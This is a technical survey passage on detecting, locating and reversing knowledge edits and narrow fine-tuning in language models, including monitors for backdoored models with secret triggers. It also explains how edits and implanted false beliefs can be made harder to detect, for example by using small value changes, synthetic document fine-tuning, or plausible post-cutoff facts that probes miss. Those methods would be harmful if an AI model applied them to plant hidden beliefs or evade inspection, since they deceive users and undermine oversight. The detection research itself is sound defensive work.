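Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave traces in its activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts to a fine-tuned model and its original. They subtracted the original's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's in a middle layer and averaged the differences at each position. They then checked which words this average difference made more likely, and added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model answered ordinary prompts, to exaggerate the change. After training on invented facts about baking, for example, the words included "culinary", and the exaggerated responses contained recipes.

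The researchers tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts. An AI agent tried to work out what each model's training was about. With the activation results and up to five questions to both versions of the model, it identified at least the broad subject or aim for 91 percent of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions. It identified specific details, scoring at least four out of five points, for 30 percent of the models with the activation results and 1 percent without them.

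The trusted copy can be older than the immediate predecessor. In two of the model families, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, which had no chat training. That comparison includes all the changes from chat training, but the narrow subject still stood out.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its training error by favoring baking-related predictions whatever the text is about. Removing this tendency made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models they checked, and improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them.

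Adding ordinary web pages to the training data mostly removed the trace. With equal numbers of web pages and documents about the false fact, no agent averaged more than two points. Adding web pages sometimes also weakened the false fact, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat training left little or no trace in the first place.

The experiments didn't include ROME edits, but the formula for p predicts the result. At the edited layer's MLP output, the edited and unedited models differ by p · δ at every token. Only p varies, so the differences all lie along the direction of δ. They would be small, since p in GPT-J is typically about 0.008 if the overlaps are evenly spread. But both models process the same text, so the only noise comes from rounding, and averaging over many texts isn't necessary. Ten edits in the same layer would spread the differences over at most ten dimensions.

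A trace like this comes from the same overlap between keys that causes spillover, but it can occur even when the model gives no wrong answers. An edit could therefore have a perfect locality score and still be detectable in the activations.

### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

An edit may also be detectable because it changes too little. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then tested whether the model used each false fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true one.

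Facts implanted with AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests. The edits often installed one aspect of a false fact, but the model failed to apply it in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. An inspector could look for such contradictions without a trusted copy of the model. These contradictions are missing ripple effects, where the edit fails to carry over to what the fact implies, rather than spillover.

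The test was demanding for AlphaEdit because each false fact came with a story several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break up into many one-sentence edits. Unedited models also contradict themselves sometimes, so an inspector would need to know how often they normally do.

Synthetic document fine-tuning worked much better. This method trains the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true. The models usually used the false fact in related tasks and defended it in debate. They mostly kept to it even when told they had just been fine-tuned on something false. Asking a model whether it has false beliefs is therefore not a reliable test.

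Slocum and colleagues also tried to detect the false facts with probes, linear classifiers applied to a model's activations. They trained one probe on ordinary true and false statements. For most facts implanted with documents, it classified the false version as true and the original as false. The exceptions were mainly blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity.

The researchers also trained a stricter probe on examples of implanted facts. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 topics that they did not edit. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier recent events. Plausible false facts were therefore the hardest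 to detect, and they are also the most likely to deceive people.

Even the successful detections may not show that the model disbelieves the false facts. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference. If so, the probe partly detected the style of the training documents.

### What an edit without spillover would hide

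The detectors differ in how much they depend on spillover:

| Detector | Evidence | Does it use spillover? |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Responses to a broad range of prompts, compared with the original's | Yes |
| Chen, Pal and colleagues | Responses or activations on unrelated prompts | Yes |
| Minder and colleagues | Activation differences on unrelated text | It uses unintended changes, but answers needn't change |
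| Youssef and colleagues | Confidence and hidden states for the edited fact | No |
| Slocum and colleagues | Related tasks, challenges and probes of the implanted fact | No |

The first two would not reveal an edit with no spillover, but the model's overconfidence in the target fact still could. This overconfidence is strongest for ROME, even though a single ROME edit does little damage to other subjects.

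Overconfidence and spillover aren't fully independent, because both tend to grow with the value change δ. An editor who used the smallest δ that still changed the answer would probably weaken both. The missing ripple effects would remain unless the editor also changed many related facts. Synthetic document fine-tuning does this, and Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of web pages because the model otherwise tended to mention the false fact when asked unrelated questions. A plausible false fact implanted this way may be harder to detect than any localized edit, although the training changes far more of the model.

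## Can an edit be read from the weights?

Someone who has a model's weights can look for an edit without asking the model any questions. If the developer has published a hash of the original file, the first check is to compare it with the hash of the copy, which takes a few seconds. A hash is a short string calculated from every byte of a file, and changing even one weight gives a different string. If the hashes match, nobody has edited the file. A mismatch doesn't show what changed or whether it matters, since fine-tuning the model or saving it in a different number format also changes the hash.

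An inspector who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones. After a ROME edit, the two versions differ in a single matrix. Without the original, the inspector has to find the edit inside a matrix that also holds what the model learned in training.

### Why a single edit stands out

Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

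- v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular directions in the space of keys, each of length 1.
- u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular directions in the space of values, also of length 1.
- σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, which give the size of each component, from largest to smallest.

Each component adds its u to the output in proportion to how far the key extends along its v. ROME's update has the same form, a column times a row. If the update is much larger than any component of the original matrix, the first component of the edited matrix will be almost identical to the update.

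Suppose W is a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1, and an edit adds 9 to the last entry. The singular values are now 10, 3 and 2, and the first component contains the edit. Removing that component removes the edit, though it leaves 0 where the original matrix had 1. If the edit adds only 1.5, the singular values are 3, 2.5 and 2. Removing the first component sets the unedited 3 to 0 and leaves the edit in place.

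In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on real models. They made single ROME edits and compared each update with the components of the edited matrix. They then removed up to 15 of the largest components and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's. The table covers 310 CounterFact edits, except for the similarities, which come from a smaller sample.

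| Model | Similarity of first component to the update | Original answer after removing one component (%) | Best result (%) | New answer remaining at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 87.1 | 94.5 (11 removed) | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32.3 | 80.0 (14 removed) | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 5.5 | 80.0 (15 removed) | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | below GPT-J's | 31.9 | 62.9 (13 removed) | 26.1 |

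In GPT-2 XL, the first component is essentially the edit. In Llama 3, the second, third and fourth components all resemble the update more than the first does, but none has a similarity above 0.37. This would happen if the update were about as large as several of the matrix's own components, because the decomposition would then mix them. The edit is still among the largest components, but removing it also removes more of the original matrix.

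### How complete is the reversal?

The reversal needs no training and no information about the edited fact. It also seems to do little other damage. Removing 15 components from the edited Llama 3 left its scores on six general language tests about the same.

However, these scores can overstate how well the reversal restores the original output, because they compare only the next token. Llama 3 originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and after the reversal it wrote "for the New York Jets". This counts as a success because both begin with "for". GPT-2 XL originally continued "National Highway 45 is located in the country of" with "Georgia", and after the reversal it wrote "Mexico", which counts as a failure. Removing an edit is easier than restoring the model's exact original output.

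For ROME, removing 15 components gives nearly the best result in all four models, so an inspector doesn't need to know the best number. The number matters more for other methods. With MEND, the editor that relies on a trained helper network, removing one component restored 74 percent of GPT-2 XL's original answers, but removing three restored only 20 percent. With AlphaEdit, the best result for GPT-2 XL restored 81 percent of the original answers and required removing 475 components from each edited matrix. The best result for Llama 3 restored 64 percent and required removing 2,162, more than half of the components in each matrix. Youssef and colleagues attribute the difference to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes an edit less prominent, but its penalty on large updates could have the same effect. Either way, an inspector who doesn't know the editing method has no obvious way to decide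 how many components to remove.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

A model may contain useful corrections as well as a malicious edit, and removing the largest components would erase them all. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, propose a more selective method. It works as follows:

1. Decompose the edited matrix and keep its largest components separate from the rest.
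2. Give every entry of those components' u and v vectors a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can shrink the entry.
3. Make a reference model by removing the large components altogether, as Youssef and colleagues do.
4. Train the gates until the model's predictions for the selected facts match the reference model's, with a penalty for changing the layer's output at any token other than the subject's last.

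After each shrinking step, the method restores the vectors to their original length. It uses only the edited model, but someone has to supply the list of facts to reverse.

The researchers made 100 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with ROME and reversed 50 of them. The model then matched the unedited model on 76 percent of the reversed facts, up from 28 percent before the reversal. It kept the same next token on 84 percent of the edits that were meant to stay, compared with 31 percent when the researchers removed all the large components. Reversing one fact at a time usually worked better. MEMIT edits were harder to separate, probably because they are spread over several layers. In the same test with MEMIT, Llama 3 matched the unedited model on 59 percent of the reversed facts and kept 55 percent of the other edits.

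A simpler remedy is to use AlphaEdit to edit the selected facts back toward the reference model's answers. On the ROME edits above, this did as well as the gates on the reversed facts and preserved more of the others (91 percent). The gates did better on zsRE. In GPT-2 XL, for example, they preserved 77 percent of the remaining ROME edits, compared with 47 percent for re-editing.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that different edits occupy sparse and fairly separate parts of the large components, as long as there aren't too many edits. The results are compatible with this conclusion but don't establish it. Training the gates finds a change that restores the old answers, but the edits may not be stored where that change is made, just as a successful edit may not show where the original fact was stored. The results also depend heavily on the penalty in step 4. Without it, GPT-2 XL kept only 23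 percent of the remaining CounterFact edits instead of 74 percent.

### Has anyone edited this matrix?

Reversal assumes that the inspector already suspects an edit. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, edited matrices are easy to distinguish from unedited ones because their rows are more alike. ROME's update has rank one, so each of its rows points either one way or the opposite way. In these two models, more than 80 percent of the update's rows point the same way, and adding them to the matrix makes its rows more similar. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between rows was about 0.0001 before editing and between 0.006 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the relation. In Llama 3, about half of the update's rows point each way, and the similarity hardly changes.

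Youssef and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which also works to some extent on Llama 3. They had each model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, removing between 0 and 15 of the largest components, and counted the different continuations each passage received. For GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with the unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3, the average rose from 1.36 to 1.84. They report averages rather than error rates, so it is hard to know how often the test would wrongly flag an unedited model. The gap for Llama 3 is also small, and an inspector would need to know what average is normal for the model being tested.

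The two tests detect different things. The similar rows come directly from the update and would be there even if the edit had no side effects. The Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the edited facts, so the extra continuations probably come partly from spillover. Removing the components that contain the edit also removes whatever it was adding to unrelated text.

### Recovering the new answer

Another method, EditScope, tries to infer the object that an edit inserted from the edited matrix alone. Youssef and colleagues put 600 edited matrices into the model, one at a time, and gave it the same five meaningless tokens as input each time. They trained the weights around the edited matrix until the model responded to each matrix with the object its edit had inserted, then tested the model on new edits.

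For ROME and a close variant, EditScope identified the new object in 88 to more than 99 percent of cases when the edits used relations from its training set, and in 85 to more than 99 percent when the relations were new. Results were best on GPT-2 XL and worst on Qwen2.5. The researchers attribute this success mainly to overfitting, the excessive confidence in the new object that also makes ROME edits visible in a model's outputs. The method also worked for MEND, but for AlphaEdit it identified the right object less than 3 percent of the time.

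Many of the test answers may have appeared in EditScope's training data even though the test relations were new, because different relations can share the same objects. In CounterFact, for example, "Sweden" is an inserted answer both for where an organization is located and for where a film was created.

The bigger difficulty is that the 600 training matrices were all edits of the original matrix. An inspector who has the original can subtract it from the suspect matrix to isolate the edit. An inspector who doesn't would have to make the training edits on top of the suspect one, which the experiments didn't test. EditScope is therefore good evidence that an edited matrix contains a readable copy of the new answer, but it is less clearly useful to someone who has only the edited model.

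### Identifying the subject from two versions

With both versions, an inspector can often name the edited subject as well. ROME's update is Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the subject's key and C describes how ordinary keys are distributed. Let ΔW be the edited matrix minus the original. Multiplying it by C cancels the correction:

ΔW · C = Λkᵀ

Every row of the result is a multiple of the edited key. Similarly, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, prove that for a batch of MEMIT edits, every row of ΔW · C is a weighted sum of the edited keys. The rank of ΔW normally equals the number of edits.

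A key is a list of neuron activations, so it doesn't name its subject. The researchers therefore start from a list of candidate names, put each one into a generic sentence such as "The mother tongue of … is", and record its key, kⱼ. This works because a subject's key is much the same in different sentences. They then rank the candidates by

score = ‖Vᵀkⱼ‖ / ‖kⱼ‖

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the rows of ΔW · C. A score of 1 means that the candidate's key is a weighted sum of the edited keys, and a score of 0 means that it is perpendicular to all of them.

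After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the top 100 names from a list of 2,000 candidates included 99 percent of the edited subjects. The figure was 94 percent for Qwen2.5 and 95 percent for GPT-J. Choosing names by how much the model's next-token probabilities had changed found only 68 percent in Llama 3. Extending the list to ten million names lowered the Llama 3 figure only from 99 to 96 percent. C doesn't need to be exact, because an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from 100,000.

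AlphaEdit does not prevent this. Sun and colleagues adjusted the score for its projection and again found 99 percent of the subjects in Llama 3. An edit that is hard to detect from the edited matrix alone can thus still be obvious when someone subtracts the original matrix.

They present this mainly as a privacy risk. If a developer uses an edit to delete someone's phone number, anyone with both versions of the model may be able to work out whose number it was and ask the older one for the number. An editor who expects this can partly obscure the traces.

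### Near neighbours and other false leads

The score probably also ranks some unedited subjects highly, though this is an inference from the formula, not one of the paper's results. For a single ROME edit, the score is the cosine similarity between the candidate's key and the edited key, so any subject with a similar key scores highly. In the earlier example, editing the fact with the key (3, 1) gives the key (3, 0) a score of 0.95 and the key (3, −1) a score of 0.80, although their whitened overlaps with the edited key are only 0.4 and −0.2. The scores are higher because multiplying by C recovers the key as it was before whitening, including the directions that most keys share.

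In a batch, an unedited subject can even get a perfect score. If the edited facts have the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), they span the whole plane, so an unedited subject with the key (3, 0) also scores 1. The paper's proof avoids this problem by assuming that unedited subjects' keys lie clearly further from the span of the edited keys. The high success rates suggest that this is usually true for batches of 100. But as a batch grows, its keys span more of the space. A random key in GPT-J, which has 16,384 neurons per MLP, would score about 0.08 against 100 edits and about 0.5 against 4,000.

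In the experiments, the candidate list always included the edited subjects. If the edited subject were missing, a neighbour would score highest, and the inspector might identify the wrong subject as edited. For example, if Michael Jordan were the edited subject but not on the list, Kobe Bryant might come first.

Knowing the subject isn't enough to identify which fact changed. Sun and colleagues therefore try 1,000 prompts with each recovered name and rank them by how much the model's uncertainty about the next word has fallen, relative to the uncertainty that remains. For the 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the right prompt ranked first in 51 percent of cases and in the top 20 in 94 percent. On zsRE, the figures were 33 and 76 percent.

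Some of the failures to identify the edited fact come from spillover. One edit changed where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, but the correct prompt ranked seventeenth, behind prompts about where the band's headquarters are and where it was developed. The edit had apparently raised the model's confidence about several places connected with the band. Damage to other facts about the same subject thus makes it easier to tell that someone has edited the subject, but harder to tell which fact they meant to change.

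### Watching for fine-tuned behavior

Subtracting the original weights is also useful after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, decompose the difference for two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix. They keep the 20 largest components of each and use their u vectors, the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the output. While the model runs on ordinary conversations, a monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the hidden states and each direction. It then flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

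If the monitor has recorded n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n along any one direction, so it has a 2/n chance of being the new highest or lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. The method ignores the last three layers, so a 32-layer model gives 1,160 directions, and after 45,000 inputs the limit is about 5 percent.

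The actual rate was below 1 percent on models with backdoors, which stop following their safety training when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged between 93 and 100 percent of the responses to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67 percent, probably because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations.

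On models that had been through unlearning, the monitor flagged between 36 percent (after RMU) and 95 percent of responses about the removed topic. It flagged 91 percent for the Harry Potter model, on which the procedure of Pope and colleagues found few differences. Their procedure compared outputs across many subjects, whereas the monitor only has to detect questions about Harry Potter.

Zhong and Raghunathan also decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 show a similar contrast, where a change can be read without the original only if it is large compared with what was already in the matrix.

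The method can also help with open-ended searches. The researchers ran a million conversations through three chat models and had a language model describe those with the most extreme similarities. For Qwen 2.5, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for the other models. In a follow-up test with suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in half of its responses, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama. But such a search can find only behavior that occurs in the conversations. For a single ROME edit, the monitor would track one direction, δ, and would probably respond only when a conversation mentioned the edited subject or one with a similar key.

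### One edit, a batch and ordinary fine-tuning

A rank-one difference doesn't by itself prove that someone used ROME, because gradient descent on a single key also produces one, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out. The rows of the gradient descent update are multiples of the key itself, without ROME's correction by C⁻¹. An inspector could therefore compare candidate keys with ΔW before and after multiplying ΔW by C, and see which gives the closer match. In practice, even one training sentence has many tokens, each with its own key, and fine-tuning usually changes many matrices.

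| Change | Where the versions differ | Rank of the difference | What an inspector can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ROME edit | One matrix | 1 | The subject, and often the fact |
| A batch of N MEMIT edits | One matrix in each of several layers | Normally N | Most of the subjects, if they are on the list |
| Fine-tuning on many examples | Most or all matrices | Usually high | Broad subjects and behaviors |

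Rounding blurs the exact rank when a file stores its weights with few digits, so an inspector would count the large singular values instead.

Larger batches of edits are generally harder to undo without the original weights. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in one batch, removing components restored at most 67 percent of the original answers in Mistral 7B and 47 percent in Qwen2.5, compared with 75 and 55 percent after single edits. The number of edits matters less when both the original and edited weights are available. Using only the total difference between the two, Sun and colleagues still identified 95 to 98 percent of the edited subjects after ten successive batches of 100 CounterFact edits.

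Most of these traces come from the edit itself, not its side effects. ΔW would have the same rank, and its rows would point to the same key, even if no unrelated answer had changed. Someone with both versions of the model could therefore detect a perfectly local edit as easily as one that damaged hundreds of facts. However, a larger value change δ scales up the spillover and also gives the update a larger singular value, which makes the edit easier to find without the original.

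With both versions, the inspector can also calculate the spillover in the edited layer instead of sampling it. Multiplying ΔW by another fact's key gives p · δ, the change in that fact's value. The inspector would still have to run the model to see which answers change, but could start with the facts whose values changed most.
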